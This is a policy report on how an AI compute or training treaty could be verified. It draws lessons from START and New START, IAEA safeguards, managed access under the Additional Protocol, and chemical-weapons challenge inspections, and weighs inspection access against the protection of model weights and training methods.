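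Under the exception, a host could keep ordinary security at a missile base that its rival knew about and could visit, without justifying each roof, net or shelter. A company could make the same argument for the fences, windowless walls and radio shielding at a declared data centre, provided that inspectors had some other way to check what the treaty limited. The exception would not cover the same walls around an undeclared data centre, because they would hide the site's existence.

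The rules were much stricter where the two sides tested new missiles. Both treaties expressly banned concealment at test ranges, including measures that hid which missile belonged to which launcher. START I also made each side broadcast the measurements a missile took during a test flight. It banned encrypting or jamming these signals and required each side to give the other the recordings afterwards. On up to eleven test flights a year, the owner could encrypt or withhold some data from the front of the missile, which carries the warheads. Under New START, the two sides exchanged flight data only by mutual agreement and in equal amounts.

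Large training runs are the closest AI equivalent of these flights, because developers create new capabilities during them. The draft SL5 standard also calls for the strongest protection during these runs, including encryption of the data that chips send one another. An AI treaty that copied START's rules for test ranges would therefore prohibit some of the security measures that companies are being urged to adopt. A treaty that copied only the rules for bases would permit most of those measures but verify little about the training itself.

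Missile designers had less to lose from openness than AI developers do. Flight data helped a rival estimate how much a missile could carry, but the rival still had to design and build its own missiles. Someone who steals a better AI training method can use it immediately if they have enough chips.

One article of New START would be easy to transfer to AI. It required a side that expected its actions to look ambiguous to take steps to prevent misunderstanding, such as telling the other side in advance about a deployment or a higher state of readiness. A government could do the same before an AI company moved its researchers into shielded rooms and cut its outside connections. The notice would give the rival one less reason to assume a sudden breakthrough, though it would not prove that the company was obeying a limit.

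### How the exchange ended

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says Moscow cited American violations, including a complaint that the United States had wrongly left 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers out of its count by classifying them as converted. Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) links the suspension to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine the year before. These explanations could both be true, since a government can have a real complaint about counting but act on it only when relations collapse.

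In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to respect New START's limits for a year after it expired. Donald Trump did not extend the treaty, which he called badly negotiated and "grossly violated", and it expired on 5 February 2026, along with its ban on hiding missiles from satellites. Two days later the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. Lewis and Stein, both arms control specialists, saw little agreement on what a new treaty would look like.

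The six months passed without one. In an August article, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"), the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington wanted an improved agreement that included China. A source told the paper that Russia and the United States were not holding talks on this and that Moscow saw no point in new proposals. China refuses to join a deal until the other two make large cuts.

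In November the three countries' leaders agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), another Sputnik article. This shared aim does not replace the database or the inspections.

Either side could leave New START on three months' notice, and the other would keep the information it had already received. Silos stay in the same place for decades, so old coordinates remain useful. A large data centre would also keep its address, though its chips and staff would change within a few years. An AI company asked to hand over information under a similar treaty would have to assume that the rival would still have it after inspections stopped.

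### How visible data centres already are

The largest data centres are more like missile silos than mobile launchers, and declaring their addresses to a rival would reveal almost nothing. They cannot move, and, as Harack and colleagues noted, outsiders can see both the buildings and their power supplies. A company also leaves records when it buys land, applies for building permits or asks for a grid connection. Some developers announce their sites. OpenAI has named Abilene, Texas, as the location of one of its largest data centres, and xAI has openly built one of its own in Memphis, Tennessee.

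A rival can also use the capacity of a site's electricity supply to estimate the maximum number of chips that can run there at once. The estimate is rough, because cooling uses some of the power and some chips need more than others, but it would expose a company that declared only a small fraction of its chips.

Knowing about the well-known sites does not tell a rival how many others exist, however. A list compiled from satellite images and permits could miss sites whose builders took more trouble to hide them. It is also less likely to distinguish a modest cluster of AI chips from the ordinary servers of a bank or a web company. A declaration would add the most information about these smaller and mixed sites. It would also give away more about them than about the giant sites, because the rival might not have known the smaller and mixed sites existed.

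The draft SL5 standard could make the largest sites even easier to find, because a company that kept each of its biggest training runs in one building would need a very large building and power lines big enough to supply it.

### When a thief can copy the asset

Knowing a silo's location is useful mainly to a government prepared to start a nuclear war, and fear of retaliation discourages that. A spy also cannot carry off a missile unnoticed. A thief can copy model weights in peacetime, and the threat of retaliation is weaker because even an owner who notices may not be able to prove who did it. Disclosure that leads to the theft of weights is therefore more harmful than the disclosure of silo locations was under START.

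The address itself is not a valuable secret. A hacker who breaks in over a network does not need it. A spy who wants to bribe a guard, enter the building or pick up radio signals from the machines does need it, but can usually find a very large building without a treaty declaration. The physical controls in the SL5 draft are meant to counter these attacks. A company that can protect its weights only while the address is secret has inadequate security, whether or not inspectors visit.

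Detailed drawings are more dangerous to share. START's site diagrams showed roads, entrances and buildings large enough for a missile. An equivalent diagram of an AI site might show which rooms hold the weights and how cables and staff reach them. START let owners leave out buildings with doors too narrow for a missile, but a copy of the weights fits on a few disks, which a thief can carry through any door. A treaty that limited chips could still use a size test, because a cluster big enough for a forbidden training run needs a heavy power supply and a lot of cooling. Inspectors could ask to see only the rooms that have both. The weights would probably be in one of those rooms, though, because the chips need them to train or run the model.

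Sabotage is a separate risk, and coordinates to the nearest mile are precise enough for a saboteur. Engineers build silos to withstand a nuclear explosion some distance away, but a data centre depends on transformers, power lines and cooling equipment, much of it outdoors, which an attacker could damage with ordinary explosives or a small drone. Unlike a missile, though, a model can be backed up. A company with a copy in another enclave could resume work once it had repaired the site or found enough chips elsewhere. The ease of copying a model therefore makes theft worse but limits the damage from sabotage.

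START required each side to declare how many mobile missiles it had and where they were based, but let it keep their current positions secret to protect them. An AI company could likewise declare its buildings and chips while concealing which machines held the weights at any moment. This would work for a treaty that limited the number of chips, but not for one that limited training, because an inspector would have to know what the chips were doing, which is part of what the company wants to hide.

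The right to suspend checks in a crisis would be harder to copy in an AI treaty. If inspectors lost sight of a missile force for two months, its owner could not easily build many more missiles in that time, and the inspectors could count them again afterwards. But two months could be long enough for a large training run. If a government could close its data centres to inspectors during an emergency, the inspectors would later find the same buildings and chips, and perhaps no sign of a new model.

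## How nuclear plants admit inspectors and keep out attackers

The United States and Russia inspected each other under START, but civilian nuclear plants admit inspectors from a neutral body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA checks that governments do not divert civilian uranium or plutonium to bombs, and calls these checks safeguards. It also advises governments on protecting nuclear plants from thieves and saboteurs, so operators have to show its inspectors some of the things it advises them to hide.

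Most countries accept safeguards because they joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Every member without nuclear weapons must put all its peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards. The five members the treaty recognises as nuclear powers are exempt, though each has voluntarily opened some civilian plants to inspectors. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both among these five, so they have less experience of hosting IAEA inspectors than Germany or Japan.

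### What a plant tells the inspectors

The basic rules are in INFCIRC/153, a model agreement from 1972 reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The agreement relies mainly on accounting. The operator records every batch of nuclear material that enters or leaves an area of the plant and regularly counts what is there. Inspectors then compare the count with the records. If the records show 1,000 kilograms of uranium and the count finds 998, the two-kilogram difference is "material unaccounted for", and the inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain it. The IAEA worries most about losses approaching a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. It sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

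Before any nuclear material arrives, the government must also give the IAEA the plant's address, purpose, capacity and general layout, and the route the material will take. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum it needs. If the government considers a design particularly sensitive, it can require inspectors to study it at the plant and leave it there, provided they can come back to it. It can also ask for a separate accounting area around a commercially secret step in the process. The inspectors then account for that step using what enters and leaves the area.

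In a guide for governments that host inspectors, the IAEA describes how it checks these designs. Checks start before builders pour concrete, because inspectors can't see inside a finished wall. They may photograph the moulds for the concrete, walk through the building with its plans, scan the pipes with a laser and confirm the plant's GPS coordinates. These coordinates are far more precise than the locations the Soviet Union agreed to declare under START.

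During routine inspections of a working plant, inspectors have access only to agreed "strategic points" and to the accounting and operating records. They normally give a week's notice, or 24 hours at plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, but can make some visits unannounced.

These rules were much better at checking declared plants than at finding secret ones. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that each government can choose to accept. A government that accepts it must provide a map of every nuclear site and describe each building there and its use. It must also declare related research that involves no nuclear material, and its plans for the next ten years.

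Inspectors can then ask to see any place on a site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also wipe surfaces for dust at a location they name elsewhere in the country, since uranium particles can reveal what was handled in a building. The IAEA must give written reasons for requesting access, and usually has to let the government answer a question first. It may not use these visits to systematically check every declaration.

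### What the host may cover

Under Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, the host government can request managed access, which limits what inspectors see. It can do so to stop the spread of information useful to bomb-makers, to protect trade secrets, or to meet "safety or physical protection requirements". A plant can therefore cover the screens in its guard room on the same legal basis as it covers a secret machine. The government can tell the IAEA in advance which places will need managed access.

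The arrangements under Article 7 must still let inspectors obtain "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The host can influence how inspectors get this assurance, but can't prevent them from getting it. Article 7 therefore treats secrecy differently from the 1972 anti-concealment clause, because it lets a plant deliberately hide things, and openly say so, if inspectors can still check for undeclared material and activities. Chemical weapons inspectors work under a similar rule.

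The recognised nuclear powers negotiated their own versions of the protocol. The preamble to the one that the UK government (2018) agreed refers to the need to respect "physical protection and other security provisions in force". The U.S. Code bars inspections under the US protocol from covering personnel, pricing or research data unless the protocol requires it.

### Who the inspectors are and whom they may tell

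A government can refuse individual inspectors. The IAEA proposes each one with details such as nationality and qualifications, and under the 1972 agreement the government has 30 days to accept or reject the proposal. Under the Additional Protocol, a government that does not object within three months counts as having accepted. A government can also withdraw its acceptance later. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the IAEA's Director General can take the matter to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors.

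A government can reject an inspector it suspects of spying, but it can also use this right to weaken inspections. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, acknowledged that Iran's safeguards agreement formally allowed this but said it seriously affected the agency's work.

The IAEA may not publish what it learns through safeguards or pass it to any government, organisation or person. The main exception is that it may give specific information to its Board of Governors, and to staff who need it, as far as its work requires. The Board's access matters because its members can include governments hostile to the country under inspection. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA must have a confidentiality system, approved by the Board, which covers staff conditions of employment and what happens after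 a breach.

### What a plant keeps from attackers

The IAEA last revised INFCIRC/225, its recommendations for guarding nuclear plants, in 2011. Governments decide how to turn them into law. The strictest measures apply to the material most useful for a bomb, such as two kilograms or more of plutonium. Operators keep it in a guarded inner area inside a fenced outer one, and admit as few people as possible. Anyone whose trustworthiness the operator has not checked needs an escort. For shipments, the recommendations include avoiding predictable schedules and telling as few people as possible in advance.

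The IAEA's guide on secrecy, *Security of Nuclear Information* (NSS 23-G), defines sensitive information as information whose disclosure, alteration or loss could compromise nuclear security. It gives the example of attackers who obtain a plant's protection plan and learn how many guards to expect, how the guards are armed, how soon reinforcements would arrive and where the important targets are.

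The guide lists the kinds of information that plants should consider protecting. Comparing this list with the safeguards rules shows where the two conflict:

| Information | What the IAEA's inspectors receive | What security guidance advises |
|---|---|---|
| Location and purpose | Address, purpose and capacity | Classification may be impractical if the facts are already public |
| Nuclear material | Full accounts, which they check by measurement | Protect the quantity, form and accounts |
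| Buildings | General layout, and a site map under the Additional Protocol | Protect plans that would help an attacker |
| Guards and alarms | No required report, though inspectors may see some of them | Protect all details, including response plans |
| Shipments | For larger exports, the quantity, place and approximate dates, normally two weeks before packing | Protect the quantity and form, and limit who knows the schedule |
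| Staff | Who is responsible for accounting | Protect personal information about employees and contractors |

Guards and alarms cause little conflict between inspection and security, since an inspector can find out whether uranium is missing without knowing how many guards work at night. The conflict is sharpest over the accounts of nuclear material and the notices of exports, which would be useful to a thief but which the IAEA needs to do its work. The guide recommends controlling who receives this information. It advises a government that shares secrets with an international organisation to agree first on how the recipient will protect them, to a standard consistent with the government's own.

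The guide also warns against two mistakes that an AI company could easily make. The first is checking each document separately, which could give away too much because harmless facts can reveal a secret when someone combines them. The second is classifying too much, which is expensive, conflicts with openness, and may lead staff to stop taking the labels seriously.

### An inspection from the gate to the laboratory

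A hypothetical inspection of a plant that makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium shows how the inspection and security rules fit together. A week beforehand, the IAEA tells the government the inspector's name and which areas she will visit. At the gate, guards check her identity and equipment and give her an escort. Government representatives may also accompany her, as long as they don't delay her.

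The inspector compares the plant's records with the reports the government sent to the IAEA. She picks some of the uranium containers and asks the staff to move them, because inspectors may not operate the plant. She weighs the containers, measures their radiation and collects duplicate samples. She also checks that nobody has broken the IAEA's seals on stored containers and reviews the recordings from its cameras. She sees mostly uranium and learns little about the plant's defenses.

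If the government has accepted the Additional Protocol, an inspector can ask to see a small building on the site map, which in this example is the plant's security control room. The manager has two hours to prepare, and he covers the alarm screens and removes a chart of the guards' patrols. The inspector looks around, takes radiation readings and wipes a few surfaces to collect dust. If she saw a locked cabinet large enough to hold a uranium container, she could ask him to open it or to let her measure it from outside. He could not simply refuse and cite Article 7 of the Protocol, because she still would not know whether the cabinet held uranium.

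The inspector takes samples, measurements and her notes out of the plant. A sensitive photograph may stay there under an IAEA seal, so that inspectors can consult it on later visits and the operator cannot replace it unnoticed. The IAEA sends the samples to a laboratory and tells the government within 60 days what its inspectors did under the protocol. It reports its findings on any open question within 30 days of reaching them. The government therefore learns what interested the inspectors, much as a company would from the visitor logs in the draft SL5 standard.

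Plants can cover things most easily when the inspector did not come to check them. Plants also sometimes block the view by accident. The guide for host governments describes a store for spent reactor fuel where builders parked a crane in front of a surveillance camera during an expansion. The inspectors used measurements of the store to confirm that nobody had changed the routes fuel could leave by.

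### Iran's charges against the Agency

Iran is the hardest test of this system because the United States and Israel, which accuse it of seeking a bomb, have also attacked the plants that the IAEA inspects. In June 1981, Israel bombed a nuclear research centre in Iraq. An IAEA booklet (1983) maintained that Iraq had been abiding by its safeguards obligations. Such attacks give the host a strong reason to stop telling inspectors where things are.

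In June 2021 an attack damaged a workshop in Karaj, Iran, that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran removed the IAEA's cameras and said it was investigating whether the attackers had used them. In June 2025 Iranian media claimed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed, citing documents that Iran said its intelligence service had obtained from Israel. Iranian officials also accused Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, of preparing the ground for war through his reports.

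The IAEA categorically denied that its cameras had helped anyone attack Karaj. Grossi showed one of them to journalists in December 2021 and called the suspicion absurd. The cameras stored images in a sealed housing and did not transmit them. After the 2025 attacks, Grossi said a decision to use force was political and had nothing to do with the IAEA's reports. No independent body has confirmed that the Iranian documents are genuine or that they show what Iran claims.

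Information has also become public in other well-documented ways. In 2007 the UN Security Council put Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading military scientist, on a published sanctions list. Inspectors have to name anyone they ask to interview, and his entry disclosed that the IAEA had asked to interview him and that Iran had refused. He died in an ambush in 2020, which Iran blamed on Israel. Another scientist on the list, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bomb in 2010 and died in the Israeli attacks of June 2025.

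The IAEA's confidential reports also become public quickly. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes that several news agencies described the latest one on 13 November 2026, the day member states received it. Israel is an IAEA member, so it can read these reports legally. They give uranium stocks and the state of each plant, but not the kind of detail in a floor plan.

None of this shows that an inspector passed secrets to Israel, and Israel had other sources. An Iranian opposition group had exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and in 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services had found another at Fordow. In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. Israel therefore did not need the IAEA's help to find the main sites or identify senior scientists. It might still have benefited from details in the reports,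 and the public evidence cannot rule out a leak by an individual. Even without a leak, the legal routes were enough to give Iran a reason for concern.

### How the inspections stopped

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board declared that Iran was in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later bombed the main enrichment sites. Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. The law, which took effect a week later, made inspections conditional on approval by Iran's Supreme National Security Council.

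Inspectors later returned to some undamaged plants. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps towards normal inspections. Iran abandoned the arrangement two months later, after the UN restored sanctions and the Board passed another critical resolution. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and strikes hit nuclear facilities again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

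When the IAEA's Board met in November 2026, the agency still had no access to the Iranian sites bombed in June 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Its only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant. Before the first attacks, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent that bombs usually need. It no longer knows where that uranium is or how much remains.

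The site in the worst position is an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the attacks prevented them. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is, so it could not have leaked the location.

Each side has a serious argument about access. Iran considers it "irrational" to expect normal inspections during attacks, according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador also said blaming Iran reverses cause and effect. Iran wants the United States to lift its military threat first, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

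Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The 1972 model agreement allows a government to limit access in "unusual circumstances", but the government must then promptly arrange with the IAEA for the inspectors to do their job despite the limits. Because a war is unusual, Iran could use this rule to delay a visit to a damaged tunnel, or to keep the route and timing secret, but the rule doesn't permit it to withhold all information about the uranium for a year and a half.

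Grossi has asked for gradual technical steps instead of an immediate return to full inspections. In its November report, the IAEA acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation, but said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. Libnanews points out that this failure of verification does not prove diversion. Iran says its programme is peaceful. The IAEA would have difficulty telling whether a government was hiding uranium to protect it from bombing or to build a bomb.

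### What carries over to AI

Several of these methods would suit an AI company with strong security. The most useful is planning for inspections before construction. Companies that want to reach SL5 have to design their buildings soon, and including space for a verifier's equipment now would be cheaper than adding it after the rooms are sealed. The IAEA's practice of storing sensitive material on site would also help. The SL5 draft bans visitors' cameras and outside connections, but a verifier could keep its own equipment and records permanently at the data centre, under its own seals, and read the records there. The company would want to examine the equipment first, and the verifier would then need to check that nobody had altered it.

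Article 7 would let the company hide most of what it needs to keep from attackers, such as patrol times and alarm codes. The company could list in advance the rooms where it wanted managed access, so the verifier could object before an inspection rather than on arrival. A treaty could also let governments refuse individual inspectors, but it would have to limit refusals that left the verifier without enough experts. Few people understand both large training runs and inspections, so even a handful of refusals might cause a shortage.

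Accounting is much harder to transfer to AI. In its 1983 booklet, the IAEA said that safeguards covered nuclear material, but not explosives, poison gases or bacteria, partly because nuclear material is easy to detect and measure. Inspectors can also count chips, so they could use similar methods to check a limit on the number of chips. Checking how the chips were used is harder, because a chip that has finished a forbidden training run looks the same as one that has not, whereas removing uranium from a plant leaves a gap in the accounts. A company can also delete a model and its logs, leaving no equivalent of radioactive dust.

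Theft of weights is also harder to detect than theft of plutonium. If a plant loses ten kilograms of plutonium, a careful count may reveal the loss. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so an inspection would not reveal the theft or show whether an earlier inspection had helped to cause it. If a government blamed the inspectors, as Iran has, they could not clear themselves by showing that nothing was missing.

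Copying information from a nuclear plant rarely gives thieves everything they want, but copying centrifuge designs comes close. In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs from the Netherlands that helped Pakistan enrich uranium for its bombs. Pakistan still needed years of work and foreign parts, a delay that a thief with model weights would not face.

The owners of centrifuge technology feared that inspectors would learn their designs if allowed into the halls where the machines ran. But an operator could alter the pipes between the machines to make bomb-grade uranium, and an inspector outside the halls might not notice. In 1983 the owners agreed with the IAEA on short-notice visits, in which inspectors could enter the halls within two hours and follow an agreed route. The inspectors could see whether the pipes had changed without examining the inside of a centrifuge.

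An AI company could allow a similar walk through a data centre with less risk to its main secret, the model weights. An engineer might learn something from the shape of a centrifuge, but nobody can read terabytes of weights by looking at a server, so the company would mainly have to control what inspectors carried and connected. Training methods are more like centrifuge designs, because a visitor could remember an important one. An inspector could count the company's chips on the walk but would learn almost nothing about what they were computing.

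## Managed access at chemical plants

Chemical weapons inspectors have to find out what a factory has been making, whereas nuclear inspectors mostly follow one kind of material from plant to plant. The same vessels can produce a pesticide one month and an ingredient of nerve gas the next, much as the same chips can run a permitted job or a forbidden one. Many factories belong to private firms whose recipes would be valuable to competitors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in 1997, therefore has unusually detailed rules on what a host may hide from inspectors and what it must show them instead.

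The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments declare plants that handle chemicals on three lists, called schedules, or that make large quantities of certain other chemicals. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin and their closest ingredients. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 routine inspections of industrial plants a year, and it has done several thousand since 1997.

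Routine inspections can't find a plant that a government has left off its declaration. Article IX (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) therefore gives every member the right to request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not.

Before agreeing to inspections, more than a dozen governments held trial inspections at chemical plants in their own countries, starting in 1988 and with the firms' cooperation, to learn how much an inspector needed to see. Military sites caused more trouble. In 1984 the United States had proposed inspections of any site at any time, but by 1991 it wanted limits, because the same right would have let foreign inspectors into its own secret facilities. Britain tested ways of protecting secrets in trial challenge inspections at government sites. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections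 Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises the lessons that John Walker of the British Foreign Office drew from these trials, including that no building is so sensitive that the host cannot offer some form of access.

### From the request to the gate

A government that wants a challenge inspection writes to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council, a body of 41 governments. It describes the suspected breach and the information behind its suspicion. It must also give the location as precisely as it can, if possible to the nearest second of arc, which is about 30 metres. The Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours, and only if three quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, so an accused government would need 31 other governments to vote to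 stop the inspection.

The remaining deadlines are in Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. For a site that the host has not declared, they run as follows:

| Latest time, counted from the team's arrival in the country | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The host learns which site the inspectors want to see |
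| 12 hours after | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 hours | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours | The host has brought the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 108 hours | The inspectors enter |
| 192 hours | The inspectors finish, unless the host agrees to more than 84 hours inside |

The 108 hours allow 36 for travel to the site and 72 for negotiating its perimeter. If the two sides still disagree after that, the host's proposed perimeter is used, but it must enclose the whole area the accuser requested. Negotiation can therefore delay the inspectors without reducing that area. Access is much faster at a declared chemical plant, where the host must bring inspectors to the perimeter within 24 hours and let them in after a briefing of at most three hours.

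While they wait, the inspectors watch the exits. They may also sample air, soil and waste water in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They may check departing lorries, but not people or private cars, and experts at Tucker's workshop noted that incriminating documents could leave in a private car. This gap would matter much more at a data centre, because an employee could carry the logs of a training run out in her pocket. To hide its work, a chemical firm would have to clean pipes and drains within four and a half days, and might still leave traces.

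In 2002, 28 specialists from eight countries simulated an inspection at Tucker's workshop. In the scenario, the United States accuses a fictional state of making chemical weapons at a complex of about 50 buildings that produces farm chemicals. Only four of the 30 inspectors arrive on the first day because seats on commercial flights are scarce. The host insists on waiting for the rest of the team and then checks all their equipment. The inspectors reach the site 33 hours after the first arrival, and the host makes them wait the full 108 hours before letting them in. Once inside, they find that the host has sent home some 600 workers and that nobody can find the keys to several buildings. The host could defend almost all of these steps under the treaty.

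### What the host may cover

Inside the perimeter, the two sides negotiate over each place the inspectors want to see. Part X allows the host to:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover equipment, displays and stores;
- log off computers and turn off devices that display data;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present;
- offer the inspectors a random choice of buildings or rooms;
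- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

In return, the host must "make every reasonable effort" to show that what it has covered is unrelated to the suspected breach. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may take measures to protect national security, but not "to conceal evasion of its obligations". Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable, and may not record information clearly unrelated to the accusation.

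The host's duty at a chemical plant is weaker than under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which requires that managed access still let inspectors obtain credible assurance. At a chemical plant, the host can meet its duty by making an honest effort, even if it fails to provide that assurance. The inspectors then report how much access they had, and the Executive Council decides what to conclude.

These rules also serve a different purpose from the 1972 anti-concealment clause. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analysed a database of 33 arms control treaties and found seven bans on concealment, all in bilateral treaties. Most members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have no spy satellites of their own, and a satellite could not see what was in a reaction vessel. The convention allows a chemical plant to have a roof as long as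 inspectors can go inside.

An AI treaty could take over most of the host's list unchanged. Covering a whiteboard or removing a training recipe from a desk would not stop an inspector from counting chips. Logging off the computers is the exception, because in a data centre the computers are what the inspectors came to check. At a chemical firm, the computers hold business records, and inspectors can do much of their work without them. A treaty that limited training would have to specify which records the company must keep available.

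Choosing rooms at random suits some buildings much better than others. In the workshop's story, the host lets inspectors into five randomly chosen rooms of the 15 in a research laboratory. If one room contained a forbidden workshop, they would have a one in three chance of picking it. If two did, they would have a 57 percent chance of finding at least one. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area and asks to see it. The host refuses because its rooms were not among the five drawn. Some of the specialists thought the inspectors should not have accepted this arrangement, since random choice works best among rooms that look alike and have the same purpose, such as storage bunkers. Several would have had the team walk through the whole laboratory with the doors open and then choose five rooms to examine closely.

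Rows of identical server racks meet that condition better than laboratories do. If a forbidden training run uses 100 of a data centre's 1,000 racks, inspectors who examine 20 racks at random have an 88 percent chance of including at least one of the 100. This only helps if inspectors can tell what a rack has been computing and the company can't move the run once it knows which racks they have chosen.

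The workshop's report warns against treating managed access as a solution to the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Managed access benefits the host almost exclusively, and inspectors grow suspicious when the host asks for a lot of it. The British trials suggest that the opposite approach also carries a risk, because inspectors felt that a host who seemed too helpful was leading them.

### An instrument that reports only listed chemicals

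Chemical inspectors can test a sample without learning everything in it. Their main instrument combines a gas chromatograph and a mass spectrometer. The gas chromatograph separates a mixture by sending it through a long, thin tube, and different substances come out at different times. The mass spectrometer breaks each substance into electrically charged fragments and measures them. Software then compares the resulting pattern with a library of known chemicals to identify the substance.

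If inspectors could see all of its results, the instrument would also reveal the ingredients of a firm's unreleased products. The OPCW therefore uses "blinding" software, which withholds part of the results. According to Tucker, the software has five levels, and the two sides negotiate which one to use. At the highest level, the screen shows only whether a Schedule 1 chemical is present, without naming it. Engineers have tried to build a similar yes-or-no device for nuclear warheads, called an information barrier.

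Blinding makes the test much less useful. At the highest level of blinding, the chemist cannot see whether the sample matched the library exactly or only in part, or whether the machine is working. Changing the level during an inspection is difficult, so a team that wanted a more detailed answer would need a second machine. Teams also have little time to repeat tests. In 2002 the OPCW's staff estimated that a team could analyse at most about seven samples on site, and that it should collect them at least 48 hours before the inspection ends.

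The software also misses any poison not on the lists. The nerve agent used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, belonged to the Novichok family, which governments added to Schedule 1 only afterwards. Inspectors who suspect a new agent have to send the sample to an outside laboratory. The American host team might not allow this, because the US Senate approved the treaty in 1997 on condition that no sample leave the country for analysis.

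An automatic check on AI training would have the same blind spot. A device that reported only whether a run had exceeded a computing limit would protect the company's methods, but it would not detect a new method that produced a dangerous model with less computation. Tucker's specialists suggested dropping the blinding and doing every analysis in front of the host, who could then see what the inspectors learned. This would reassure a firm worried about what inspectors carry away on paper, but would do little for one whose main secret is short enough to remember.

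### What happens to the firm's secrets afterwards

The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* governs how the OPCW handles what inspectors learn. The OPCW may request only the minimum information it needs. It must store that information in a form that does not directly identify the plant, as far as effective verification allows. Photographs and plans that inspectors need only at one plant may stay locked up there, as at nuclear plants.

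The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) divides secrets into three classes according to the harm a leak could do. Information is "Restricted" if disclosure would harm a government or firm, "Protected" if disclosure may cause substantial damage, and "Highly Protected" if disclosure would cause serious damage. General reports on inspections are typically Restricted. Inspection reports on particular plants and unpublished facts about production are Protected, and samples, site plans and customer lists are Highly Protected. A government chooses the class for whatever it hands over, but may not use the label to hide a breach of the treaty.

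A document's classification determines how staff must store and handle it, but not who may read it. The Confidentiality Annex entitles every member state to the others' declarations, whatever their classification, so a rival government can obtain them. Each government that receives them promises to protect them, and the OPCW can ask how it does so.

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, but the Annex forbids them to disclose secrets even after that. If a government alleges a leak, the Director-General must investigate and can punish the employee. In a serious case, the Director-General can also lift the employee's legal immunity so that a court can try the case. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a firm could not recover its losses from it. The punishments for staff do not apply to outsiders, such as the Russian intelligence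 officers caught near the OPCW's headquarters in 2018.

Secrecy agreements would be less reliable for AI inspectors than for chemical inspectors. OPCW inspectors normally serve for at most seven years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspectors would have good reason to join a company afterwards, perhaps a competitor of one they had inspected, and would still remember the training methods they had seen. A treaty could provide for higher pay, or bar inspectors from working in the industry for some years after they leave. A long ban would make recruitment harder, but a short one might be enough if training methods became outdated quickly.

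### A right that nobody has used

As of July 2025, no government had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The rules for negotiating entry to a suspected site have therefore been used only in trials. Managed access has been used in routine inspections, however, where the host has already declared the plant and nobody has accused it of a violation.

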